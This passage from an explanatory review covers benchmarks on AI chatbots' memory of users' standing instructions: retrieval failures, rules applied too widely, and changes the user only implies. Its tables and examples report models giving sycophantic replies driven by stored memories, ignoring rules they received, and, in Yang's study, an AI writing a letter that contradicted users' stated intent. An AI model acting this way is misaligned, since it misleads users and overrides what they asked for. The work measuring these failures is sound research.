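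The researchers then removed one part of LIGHT at a time, using only Qwen:

| Version | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.362 | 0.295 | 0.419 | 0.350 |
| No search results | 0.375 | 0.307 | 0.427 | 0.175 |
| No notes | 0.287 | 0.316 | 0.335 | 0.175 |
| No recent messages | 0.387 | 0.334 | 0.384 | 0.175 |
| Notes not filtered | 0.312 | 0.286 | 0.351 | 0.050 |

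Removing the notes halves the score at 10 million tokens, but this is weaker evidence for keeping notes than it appears. Removing the recent messages lowers the score by exactly as much, even though the last few of some 10,000 exchanges are unlikely to contain the rule very often. In another of the researchers' experiments at this length, Qwen scored 0.350 with 5 search results, 0.150 with 10 and 0.450 with 15. There is no obvious reason why ten results should be so much worse than five or fifteen, so much of the variation is probably noise.

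The results at the three shorter lengths are based on more probes. Removing the search results raised the instruction score slightly at each of these lengths, but lowered the score for recalling facts by 31% to 50%. Five search results apparently helped Qwen find facts but not instructions. Removing the notes lowered the instruction score at two of the three lengths.

At 10 million tokens, unfiltered notes did worse than no notes. The rule may have been in the notes but gone unused among thousands of words of other material. Qwen's 32,000-token input limit in the LIGHT runs may also explain the result, because unfiltered notes alone could nearly fill it.

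### Missing or ignored

Tavakoli and colleagues read through the probes that models failed with LIGHT and describe two kinds of failure. Either the instruction is missing from the text that LIGHT gives the model, or it is there and the model doesn't follow it. An instruction is missing because LIGHT didn't save it, lost it in rewording, or saved it but didn't supply it to the model.

The researchers don't report how often each failure occurred, but the runs without LIGHT allow a rough estimate. The shortest conversations fit into the models' inputs, so the rule should have been present for every probe, yet the best model still lost 57% of the available marks. Some of those losses may come from forgotten facts, as in the mentoring example, or from harsh judging. But ignoring the rule was probably the main problem in short conversations, whereas in the 10-million-token conversations the models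 usually didn't receive the rule at all.

The two failures need different remedies. Better storage or search can recover a missing rule, but it doesn't help when the model already has the rule and doesn't follow it.

### Why similarity search misses standing instructions

Most memory systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same for the user's question. The system then ranks the passages by cosine similarity,

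cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The value is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

"Can you suggest a lentil recipe?" and "Never use tables" get dissimilar vectors because they are about different things. For the same reason, a question about hiking gear is unlikely to retrieve the bullet-point rule, and a better embedding model wouldn't solve this.

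BEAM's rules should all have a trigger, which makes them easier for similarity search to find. BEAM therefore probably understates how often the search would miss a rule meant for every reply.

Plain search returns five passages, so other passages on the same subject can crowd out even a rule with a trigger. When Tavakoli and colleagues gave plain search a larger embedding model, GPT-4.1-nano's instruction scores hardly changed, going from 0.350 to 0.337 in the shortest conversations and staying at 0.175 in the longest.

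People also tend to mention rules in passing. In a test conversation written for *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a software engineer dictating a timeline of a system failure says "Oh, and btw" and adds that every public-facing endpoint needs rate limiting. (An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests, and rate limiting caps how many it accepts.) The vector for that passage mostly reflects the system failure. Later, the engineer asks for a new password-reset endpoint without mentioning rate limits.

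To search differently when a request depends on a rule, a chatbot would first have to recognise such requests. Liu and colleagues had models guess from the request alone whether it depended on a stated rule or on a pattern in the user's earlier work. The models were right 49% to 61% of the time, while always answering "rule" would have been right 60% of the time.

### Rules that the model received and didn't follow

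Liu and colleagues also separated the two failures directly. They ran 20 such scenarios, each with ten sessions and one rule, using GPT-4.1-mini (2025) with BRIDGE, a deliberately simple memory system they built as a baseline. BRIDGE stores each session as one or more blocks, with a note about each block. It searches for the ten best blocks and gives the model three in full and the rest as notes.

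BRIDGE retrieved the block with the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the model applied the rule in only 7. In 12 of the 13 failures, the model had received the user's original words. In the other, the endpoint scenario, the model received only a note. It wrote the new endpoint without a rate limit and ended with a suggestion to "consider rate limiting".

The perfect retrieval is less impressive because the histories in the study were short, averaging about 7,000 tokens. Most sessions probably fit into a single block, and a search for the ten best blocks out of about ten leaves out almost nothing. When the researchers lengthened the histories to 24 sessions, BRIDGE found the rule in 19 of 20 scenarios, and in 17 when the added sessions were on similar subjects. BEAM's conversations are far longer than that. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that search finds rules in a long history,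 though it is strong evidence that models ignore rules they have received.

The researchers then added a step in which a model read the retrieved notes, picked out up to six standing instructions and put them in a labelled block at the top of the input. BRIDGE still stored and retrieved the same text. The model followed the rule in 18 of 19 scored scenarios with this block, compared with 10 of 19 without it. When the extra step produced a general summary instead, the model followed the rule in 8 of 20.

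Part of the gain may come from the label, which included a reminder to apply the instructions even though the request didn't mention them. The general summary's label had no such reminder. PrefEval's results show that a reminder alone can have a large effect, although BRIDGE's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to apply remembered conventions. In the version with 24 sessions on similar subjects, the instructions block raised the pass rate from 42% to 79%, but the general summary also raised it to 67%. A shorter, more prominent text seems to help there even if nobody has picked out the rules.

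LangMem, a memory system that stores each rule as a separate entry, passed 80% of the original scenarios, compared with 35% for BRIDGE in the same run. In the version with similar subjects, both systems passed about 43%.

### Newer models on BEAM

Fu and colleagues report BEAM's instruction score separately for a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, though only for the shortest conversations. They gave it either the whole conversation or the output of one of seven memory systems, including their own, SoMem. The model answered without extended reasoning. Scores for recalling facts from the same conversations are included for comparison:

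| What the model received | Following instructions | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.563 | 0.829 |
| SoMem | 0.738 | 0.737 |
| Nemori | 0.738 | 0.640 |
| Mem0 | 0.681 | 0.623 |
| A-Mem | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| MemoryOS | 0.638 | 0.609 |
| LightMem | 0.613 | 0.623 |
| E-mem | 0.544 | 0.596 |

GPT-6 Luna recalled facts better with the whole conversation than with any memory system, but it followed instructions better with six of the seven systems. With the whole conversation, it had the rule in its input and still lost 44% of the marks. As in the BRIDGE experiment, a model seems more likely to follow a rule when there is less text around it. The evidence is suggestive at best, since there are only 40 probes and the gap between the whole conversation and SoMem is seven points out of 40.

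GPT-6 Luna's 0.563 is higher than the best 2025 score for whole conversations of this length, 0.425, but the two scores may have come from different judges. Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, whereas BEAM's scoring code, according to *Wontopos Tablet 2*, uses GPT-4.1-mini by default. Changing the judge can shift a score by nearly as much as the apparent progress since 2025. When Fu and colleagues scored SoMem on the conversations of 1 million tokens, its overall score was 0.632 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.739 with GPT-6 Sol.

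Partial credit also makes the result look better. Fu and colleagues count a probe as passed if it scores at least 0.5, which gives GPT-6 Luna a pass rate of 65% with the whole conversation. If each probe has a single criterion, a score of 0.5625 and a pass rate of 65% mean that 19 replies met it fully, 7 met it partly and 14 failed. All-or-nothing scoring would then give 0.475. This split is approximate, because some other systems' scores are possible only if at least one probe has more than one criterion.

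Fu and colleagues give only overall scores for the longer conversations. Liu and colleagues tested only BEAM's shortest conversations and show the scores for each ability in a chart without exact numbers. They report that BRIDGE's instruction score rose by 10 points when the model that writes its notes no longer received the previous ten notes. Neither study shows whether current models still follow fewer instructions as conversations grow from 100,000 to 10 million tokens.

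SoMem has a feature that could avoid the similarity problem. It keeps a short file called Core for long-term preferences, "standing requirements" and other background that the model often needs, and it gives the model this file with every question. If SoMem had saved "Never use tables" in Core, the model would receive that instruction with a question about lentils, without any search. But Fu and colleagues tested removing Core only on another benchmark, LoCoMo, which has no questions about standing instructions. Overall accuracy stayed at 88.96%.

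## 2026: instructions followed too widely or too long

If SoMem kept the budget rule in Core, the file the model receives with every question, the model would have to ignore the rule whenever the user asked about something else, such as French verbs.

Most earlier tests can't detect over-application, which means following a rule or preference where it doesn't apply. PrefEval and BEAM test each rule or preference only with questions to which it applies, so a chatbot that listed costs by category in every reply would lose no points. MemoryCode is a partial exception, because the model has to drop a rule when a newer one replaces it. In *Cupid*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) objected that people's preferences depend on context and don't hold for every task. In 2026, several benchmarks tested for over-application.

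### Memories that affect the wrong replies

Pulipaka and colleagues released PersistBench in February 2026 to measure two harmful effects of stored memories. In cross-domain leakage, a memory about one part of the user's life distorts a reply about another. For example, a chatbot that knows the user struggled at school might mention this when the user asks about headaches. In memory-induced sycophancy, the chatbot endorses a belief or self-image found in the user's memories when the question calls for a neutral answer.

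The benchmark has 200 cases of each kind, plus 100 in which a good reply needs the memories. Without those 100, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the memories. Each case has a question and 4 to 16 memories. All the memories go into the system prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how well a system saves or searches them.

A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for leakage or sycophancy, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered these cases three times, and one bad reply was enough to fail the case. For the 100 cases that needed memory, the model answered once and failed if it used only some of the relevant memories. The failure rates for five of the 18 models, all now superseded, were:

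| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use needed memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o used few memories it didn't need, but it also missed about half of those it did. Gemini 3 Pro used nearly all the memories it needed, along with many it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to using only the memories it needed, apart from its sycophancy.

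Counting a case as failed after one bad reply in three makes the rates look worse. If every reply goes wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, a case fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)³.

A failure rate of 53% then corresponds to p ≈ 22%. Some cases are harder than others, so the true rate for single replies could be from 22% to 53%. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives a single-reply rate of at least 72%.

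The cases are also deliberately hard. A search program kept rewriting them to make three models fail, and the researchers then tried the most effective ones on three other models. People checked that every case was realistic, but the rates don't measure how often a chatbot makes this mistake in ordinary use.

The memories seem to cause the leakage. Randomly swapping them between cases reduced leakage failures by a factor of 2 to 12. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated closely with that of six human annotators (about 0.9 for both kinds of harm). This supports the comparison between models, but people might set the threshold for passing differently from the judge.

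PersistBench is mainly about facts and beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence about standing instructions. Its experiments with remedies are more directly useful. In one, the researchers gave the model only memories above a certain similarity to the question. Raising that threshold from 0 to 60% cut average leakage from 50% to zero, but increased failures to use needed memories from 20% to 97%. When another model selected the memories instead, both changes were smaller. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and these failures rose from 19% to 27%.

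### Two rates for right and wrong use

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to standing instructions, because it concerns how the user wants the chatbot to write. It gave ten invented users five such preferences each: a role for the chatbot to play, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. The models then wrote 39 formal messages for each user, to people such as tax officials and loan officers, for a total of 1,950 decisions about whether to apply a preference (10 × 39 × 5).

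Three annotators decided which preferences belonged in which messages. In a message to a tax official, for example, bold type was acceptable but humour was not. Let g be 1 if a preference belongs in the message and 0 if it doesn't, and let z be 1 if the judge finds it there. The two rates are then

misapplication rate = share of cases with g = 0 in which z = 1,

appropriate application rate = share of cases with g = 1 in which z = 1.

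A model that applies everything scores 100% on both, and one that applies nothing scores 0% on both. The difference between the rates is zero in either case, so only a model that distinguishes between messages can do well. Yoon and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to apply preferences only where they were appropriate. The results for four of the ten models were:

| Model | Misapplied | Rightly applied | Misapplied, with prompt | Rightly applied, with prompt |
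|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Without the extra prompt, GPT-5.2 had the largest difference between the two rates, but nearly half of the preferences it applied were unsuitable. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences belonged in a message and 3.3 didn't, so GPT-5.2's rates work out to about 1.5 suitable and 1.4 unsuitable preferences applied per message.

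Forgetting can't explain these errors, since all ten models could list every preference when asked. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules for every situation, and that prompting doesn't fully solve the problem. The second conclusion seems a little pessimistic for Gemini, because prompting cut its misapplication rate by 74 points and its appropriate use by only 4. Gemini could apparently identify the preferences that didn't belong, but usually left them out only when prompted to.

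More reasoning by itself raised both rates in the two model families that the researchers compared. It reduced misapplication only when combined with the extra prompt. In this comparison, they tested that prompt on one family, Qwen3.

### The same request in two situations

BenchPreS changes the message and its recipient together. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, with 1,227 pairs of probes. Both probes in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the situation calls for using the preference in only one of them.

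In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In one version the user has enough credit for it, and in the other only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn. The score, called selectivity, is

Δ = U⁺ − U⁻,

where U⁺ is the rate at which the model uses the preference when it should, and U⁻ the rate at which it does so when it shouldn't. As in BenchPreS, always using the preference and never using it both score zero.

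The models had to choose among four prepared replies, and in a separate run write their own:

| Model | Selectivity when choosing | Both choices right | Both written replies right | Preference used in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

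Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when that was one of the four replies offered. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to "Skip the urn" and get coffee later at another shop. A multiple-choice test would therefore make a chatbot look far better at handling a rule's scope than it is. Some of the difference, however, comes from stricter scoring, because written replies also had to suit the situation and even implicit reliance on the preference counted as using it.

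*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests a possible remedy by comparing answering directly with first deciding, for each earlier conversation, whether to apply or suppress the preferences it reveals. PairPref's results suggest that such a decision has to consider more than the topic of the request. When Lu and colleagues used a filter that checked only whether the preference was relevant to the request, it marked both sides of the pair as relevant 98.6% of the time. For example, a coffee preference is relevant to ordering coffee whether or not the user can pay for it.

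### Withdrawn, replaced or overtaken by events

A rule can also stay in use too long. Suppose a user in Zurich says, "When I ask for a budget, give each cost in euros and Swiss francs. For anything else, just euros." The rule can lapse in three ways:

- **Withdrawal.** The user says, "You can stop adding francs to my budgets."
- **Replacement.** The user says, "From now on, add pounds instead of francs."
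- **Implied change.** The user mentions moving to Lisbon for a job that pays in euros, and never refers to the rule.

Replacing an instruction is the easiest change to test well, because the reply has to contain pounds and no francs. If the user withdraws the instruction instead, the reply only has to leave out francs, so a chatbot that never stored the instruction also passes. The tester therefore needs evidence that the chatbot followed the instruction before the user withdrew it.

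*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) provides a useful design for this, in which the user sees an assistant's behaviour, dislikes it and states a new rule. The assistant gets the same probe an hour before the change and again at the end. The user's other settings stay the same, and the event is a fixed text, so every assistant receives the same wording.

After a user explicitly replaces an instruction, a chatbot may still go back to the old one if the user mentions it again. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), the user switches from visual learning to reading and later says that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When the researchers moved such a reminder closer to the final question, Qwen2.5-7B returned the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never returned it in either position. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so this may not be much of a problem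 for current chatbots.

### Changes that the user only implies

Implied changes are much harder for models than stated ones. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a study of nine models on 27,720 items. The models handled stated changes almost perfectly. When an event only implied the change, they were right on 2.2% to 13.3% of items, compared with 93.3% for people. The models' accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation.

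Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the article, which uses its own examples of life events, so the figures should be treated with some caution. If the 52-point effect is real, though, the models scored low partly because of what they thought was being tested. A model may assume that an evaluation is checking whether it remembers the original preference. According to Barlark, the conversational version also made models override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

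Two other benchmarks support the main finding, with less extreme numbers. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark tests this with three kinds of probe:

- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
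- A misleading request assumes that the user still does, and asks for a bike maintenance plan.
- A neutral request asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

The neutral request is most like a probe for a standing instruction, because the model has to apply the change without being told to. The best model got 55.2% of all probes right. Chao and colleagues found that models often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it.

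Some of their scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 multiple-choice questions about invented users. Each question comes with six months of conversations. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but doesn't state the new preference. When a preference has changed, one of the five answer options matches the old one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

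The scores below 20% are less surprising given that the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the full history, which removed many questions whose most obvious answer was correct. But that filter can't easily explain why all 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, or why their wrong answers favoured the outdated option.

Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations didn't improve their scores, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised them by 11 to 22 points. So the models probably struggled mainly to work out what the event meant for the preference, which better search wouldn't solve.

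The same study also shows why a chatbot shouldn't infer a change too quickly. The researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after planned experiences. Only 17.5% of 470 such experiences were followed by a large change in two to five of the six preferences. A chatbot that dropped a user's rules after every new job or house move would usually be wrong.

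That is compatible with people's 93.3% in the study Barlark describes, since its researchers presumably meant the implied change in each item to be clear. Testers should use only events that leave little doubt, and check with several people that they do. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) labels each change by how openly the user signals it, so that testers can score obvious and subtle changes separately.

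### One rule, three probes

The rule about francs can show how a rubric covers both scope and withdrawal. The tester makes two copies of the same history, one in which the rule is still in force and one in which the user later says, "You can stop adding francs to my budgets." Each probe starts a new session so the chatbot can't copy its answer to another probe.

For each probe, the tester first records whether the trigger applies. This is a criterion for the probe itself, and the tester should settle it before seeing any replies, as the BenchPreS annotators did. If two people can't agree on it, the probe needs rewriting. The remaining criteria follow from the answer:

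| Probe | Rule in force? | Trigger applies? | Criteria for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you draw up a budget for a week in Lisbon?" | Yes | Yes | Budget with costs in euros; every cost also in francs |
| "How much is a tram ticket in Lisbon?" | Yes | No | Price in euros; no amount in francs |
| "Can you draw up a budget for a week in Lisbon?" | No, withdrawn | Yes | Budget with costs in euros; no amount in francs |

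The criterion about euros serves the same purpose as BEAM's relevance requirement. Without the user's words "for anything else, just euros", francs in the tram reply would be unnecessary but wouldn't clearly break the rule, because "when I ask for a budget" doesn't mean "only when I ask for a budget". If the user hasn't set such a limit, the tester needs a situation in which the extra behaviour would clearly be unwelcome.

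Suppose four chatbots answer the probes, and all of them give correct amounts in euros. With partial credit, they score:

| Chatbot | Budget | Tram ticket | Budget after withdrawal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the rule | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Always adds francs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Follows the trigger but misses the withdrawal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

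A test with only the first budget probe would give three of the four chatbots full marks. Using the mean score isn't much better, since a chatbot that ignores the rule still gets 0.83. It is better to pass a chatbot only if it meets every criterion on all three probes, and to report the results of each probe separately so that readers can see what went wrong.

The same set-up can test a replacement instruction. If the user has asked for pounds instead of francs, the last probe has three criteria: costs in euros, every cost also in pounds, and no francs. In a harder version, just before the session ends, the user could mention the old habit of adding francs.

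The case where the user moves to Lisbon needs more lenient scoring, because the user may still have savings in Switzerland. A tester could accept a budget without francs, or one that includes them if the chatbot asks whether the user still wants them.

### How far "always" reaches

Suppose a user says, "Always be funny and use emojis," and later asks for a letter to a court clerk requesting more time to file a document. BenchPreS would count a joke in the letter as an error. But the preferences in BenchPreS are statements such as "She prefers a sarcastic or ironic tone", which are weaker than an instruction to "always" be funny.

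One view is that the chatbot should do as it was told. The user chose the word, can add an exception at any time, and will probably notice a joke in the draft before sending it. A chatbot that guesses what users want can guess wrong, and they may not notice. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested this with 360 participants. In one condition, the AI used its picture of the user from earlier exchanges to write a letter suspending something instead of cancelling it. In that condition, 75% of participants sent the letter, including 11 who said at the end that they had wanted to cancel. When the AI openly resisted, fewer participants finished the task, but the letters they sent followed their instructions.

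The other view is that hardly anyone means "always" literally. People who ask a chatbot to be funny are probably thinking of how it talks to them, not of letters they will sign. If the assistant sends emails by itself, the user may also never see the draft.

In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a stored preference for short answers made some models leave out information critical to the user's decision, mostly without any sign that something was missing. A user who asks for short answers presumably still wants to hear about a dangerous drug interaction, for example. The preference strongly affected the Gemini and DeepSeek models but hardly changed Luna and Haiku.

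Both sides worry about changes that the user can't see, so it makes sense for the chatbot to say what it has done. It could write a sober letter to the clerk and add, outside the letter, "I left out the jokes because this is going to a court." The user can then overrule it in one sentence. PairPref classifies replies by whether they acknowledge departing from a preference, but accepts both kinds. For a rule that includes "always", a tester could make the acknowledgement a criterion.

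Inferring limits on an instruction is easiest to justify when the text is for someone else, who never asked for emojis. For replies to the user, the literal reading seems the better default. A user who has said "Never use bullet points" should get a packing list in sentences, even if bullets would be easier to read.

The benchmarks don't settle the unclear cases because their makers mostly leave those cases out. Yoon and colleagues dropped 10 of their original 49 kinds of message, including negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. They also removed the 5.7% of candidate preferences on which their three annotators, all authors of the paper, disagreed.

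Even PairPref's coffee example is debatable. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to skip the urn, in which case Claude's reply was right. The user who made the rule would be the best person to ask, but an invented user can't be asked, so a tester should either leave such probes out of the main score or report the results under both readings.

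## 2026: testing assistants together with their own memory

Most of the tests so far gave the model either ready-made preferences or a finished history, so the system didn't have to decide during the conversation whether to save a remark and how to word it. When tested on BEAM, LIGHT takes its own notes, but from a conversation that other models had already written.

A real assistant makes these decisions without access to the user's future requests. For example, it may save the Zurich user's rule about budgets as "wants prices in euros and francs", which would add francs to the reply about tram tickets too.

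*MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the variety of a model's replies, checks for such notes. In its example, a user asks once for a piece of code in ANSI C, an old standard version of C, and the stored memory is that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C. The judge compares the memory with the original remark and decides separately whether the meaning matches and whether the memory applies the remark too broadly.

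Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Better at Working With You*, measured how well a model saves instructions. They wrote 192 instructions, of which 120 were meant to last, 48 applied only to the current task and 24 left unclear when they should apply. The model correctly saved none of the 72 instructions in the last two groups, and it saved 113 of the 120 lasting ones. But two judges agreed that it had kept the behaviour, scope and trigger intact in only 105 of the 120. So seven instructions were lost because the model didn't save them, and apparently eight more because it worded them badly. Each instruction was easier to notice than a passing remark in a long chat.

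### The same task with memory on and off

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are assistants that can use tools, for example to read notes or send files. It has 204 tasks, called episodes, in 26 groups. Each episode starts a fresh session, so the agent has to rely on its own memory for anything from earlier episodes. In most groups, the user first gives the agent a rule, a procedure or a correction, and later makes a request that depends on it without repeating it.

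In one group, the rule is that outside observers may appear in a meeting's summary but must not receive the source note. Later the user asks the agent to share a note "with the people who should receive it". In a published example, the agent sent it to all four participants, including the observer. This is a good probe because, without the rule, most people would send a meeting note to everyone who attended.

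The researchers run each evaluation episode twice, with the same model, prompt, tools, grader and random seed. Only one of the two runs has access to what the agent kept from earlier episodes. For a group of tasks f, the difference score is

Δ_f = S_f(on) − S_f(off),

where S_f is the average score on the group's evaluation episodes. The run with memory off is a floor run for the whole memory. The groups closest to standing instructions gave these results for Hermes, an open-source agent, with the model MiniMax-M2.7:

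| What the agent had to remember | Memory on | Memory off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint | 0.885 | 0.694 | +0.191 |
| A preference | 0.734 | 0.600 | +0.134 |
| A preference, with a weak cue | 0.823 | 0.600 | +0.223 |
| A rule that replaced an older one | 0.492 | 0.357 | +0.135 |
| A replacement with a limited scope | 0.701 | 0.347 | +0.354 |
| That a temporary exception had expired | 0.697 | 0.663 | +0.034 |

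The agent scored 0.885 on constraints with memory, but it also scored 0.694 without any. Part of the 0.694 comes from the scoring formula. An episode with a safety violation scores zero. Any other episode scores 0.8 times the quality of the result plus 0.2 times a mark for recovering from tool errors. In those episodes, an agent that makes no tool errors gets 0.2 whether or not it follows the rule. The difference score removes this bonus, as long as the agent gets it in both runs.

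An agent that never knew about an exception can pass the test for expired exceptions, as with the withdrawn franc rule, so the small difference there doesn't necessarily mean that memory handles them badly. Each row also rests on only a few evaluation episodes, repeated three times, so the order of the rows may be due to chance. The researchers' modified version of Hermes gained only 0.012 on ordinary preferences but 0.235 on expired exceptions.

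Turning memory on raised Hermes's overall score by 0.13 to 0.24 with each of the seven models in the study. GPT-5.4 had the largest overall gain, and its score on the memory tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.85. All seven models are now old, but researchers could repeat the comparison with any agent whose memory can be switched off.

The difference score combines everything that happens between the user's remark and the later reply. With the same model, Hermes and another agent, nanobot, both gained 0.13 overall. But on the memory tasks Hermes gained 0.26 and nanobot 0.06, while nanobot did much better than Hermes on tasks with updated information. A third agent, Agent-Zero, scored 0.27 lower on the memory tasks with its memory on. Its memory evidently made it perform worse, but we can't tell from the score whether the agent saved the wrong information, retrieved old information or got distracted.

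Xue and colleagues therefore also check the agent's logs for signs that it saved the right information, looked it up, updated it and kept irrelevant material out. Hermes got 0.64 on this second score and nanobot got 0.57. They present the score as supporting evidence, not proof that the memory caused the success, and calculating it requires access to the logs.

The information-gathering task groups help narrow down the cause, because the researchers put the correct information into memory beforehand. The agent therefore couldn't fail by not saving the information or by saving it incorrectly. With memory on, the seven models still scored only 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.65 with memory off. In one failed run, the user asked the agent to continue with a previously approved list, and the agent never searched the earlier sessions that contained the approval.

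The grading adds some uncertainty. For open-ended tasks, the judge's score was within 0.25 of the average human score in 69% of 48 samples, while two people were that close to each other in 98%. If the judge scores too high by the same amount with and without memory, the difference between the two runs doesn't change, but if it misses violations, it raises the score of the run without memory and makes memory look less useful.

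### Twenty users over 25 sessions each

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, follow invented users for much longer. Their benchmark, PraxisMemBench, has 20 users with 25 sessions each for testing, and another 500 sessions for training memory systems. One of the published histories runs from January to December. The assistant's memory and the state of its applications carry over uncorrected from one session to the next, so an incorrect note from January can still cause errors in June.

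The users tell the assistant how to do things in particular applications, for example how to post an update in a team chat and confirm it. The researchers call this procedural memory, but many of these rules are standing instructions that apply whenever the assistant uses that application. The user states a rule the first time and leaves it out of later requests. Most tasks also depend on facts about the user, which can change. Of the 360 test sessions that involve a task, 303 require both a rule and a fact. Another 140 test sessions consist of questions about the user's past.

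A judge decides whether the content has the right meaning, and programs check tool calls, files and the final state of the applications. For instance, if the user asks to return a shelf, a program can check that the return request exists. The results for some of the memory systems were:

| Memory | Procedures followed in tool tasks | Tool tasks completed | File and document tasks completed | Questions answered |
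|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct memories supplied | 94.0% | 83.9% | 77.4% | 99.3% |
| Long history in the input | 44.9% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 30.7% |
| Mem0 | 47.9% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| MemOS | 56.3% | 19.1% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code's memory | 46.5% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| Hermes | 54.5% | 26.3% | 23.2% | 10.7% |
| PraxisMem | 61.0% | 37.9% | 31.3% | 55.0% |

PraxisMem is the researchers' own system, which they trained on the other 500 sessions. Qwen3.7-Plus did the tasks throughout, so the Claude Code row reflects how that product organises its memory, not Claude's own performance. The memory systems that need a model used a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger model might well keep better notes.

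In the first row, the agent receives the right memories and only has to use them, so its score serves as an upper limit. The agent completed 83.9% of the tool tasks this way and 12.4% with Mem0, so most of the failures with Mem0 came from what Mem0 saved or supplied. The table has no baseline row for an agent without any memory, which might also have completed a few of these tasks.

With Mem0, the agent followed nearly half of the procedures. But a task can depend on several procedures and facts, and the agent fails the task if it misses even one.

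The researchers also looked at why tasks failed with MemOS, Hermes and PraxisMem. In early sessions, the necessary information was missing in 40.2% of failures, and the other 59.8% were failures to connect the right pieces of information. In late sessions, these shares were 27.1% and 72.9%. Because these are shares of all failures, the number of failures with missing information may not have fallen.

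Suppose the user has said, "When you order dinner for the family, check everyone's diet first," and later mentions that Maya no longer eats meat. The assistant may find both notes but treat them as unrelated, which the researchers call a fragmented relation. Or it may find an older note about Maya's favourite burger, which they call a competing memory. A test that only searched the memory for the rule would miss both problems.

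### How Mem0 left 57.5% of checks violated

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Zhou, Guo and colleagues reviewed about two months of one AI researcher's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had violated a correction, such as an instruction to delete debug files before stopping. From these they made 19 tasks with 29 checks. None of the tasks stated the preference being tested. They built the agents' memories and rules from only the other 123 cases.

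Six models did the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent received besides the task | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, enforced by a program | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agent therefore violated the user's preference in 57.5% of the checks. It passed nearly a third of the checks with no rule, so Mem0 raised the pass rate by only 10.9 points. Supplying the relevant rules directly raised it by another 11.5 points, so better saving, wording and search could have prevented about a fifth of the violations with Mem0 (11.5 of 57.5 points). In the rest, the agent would probably have violated the preference even if given the rule directly.

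This split is rough, because 11.5 points is only about three checks out of 29, all from one person. The paper's conclusion also slightly overstates the problem. It puts compliance below half even when the preference is in the model's input, but the agents passed 54% and 55% of the checks when given the rules directly.

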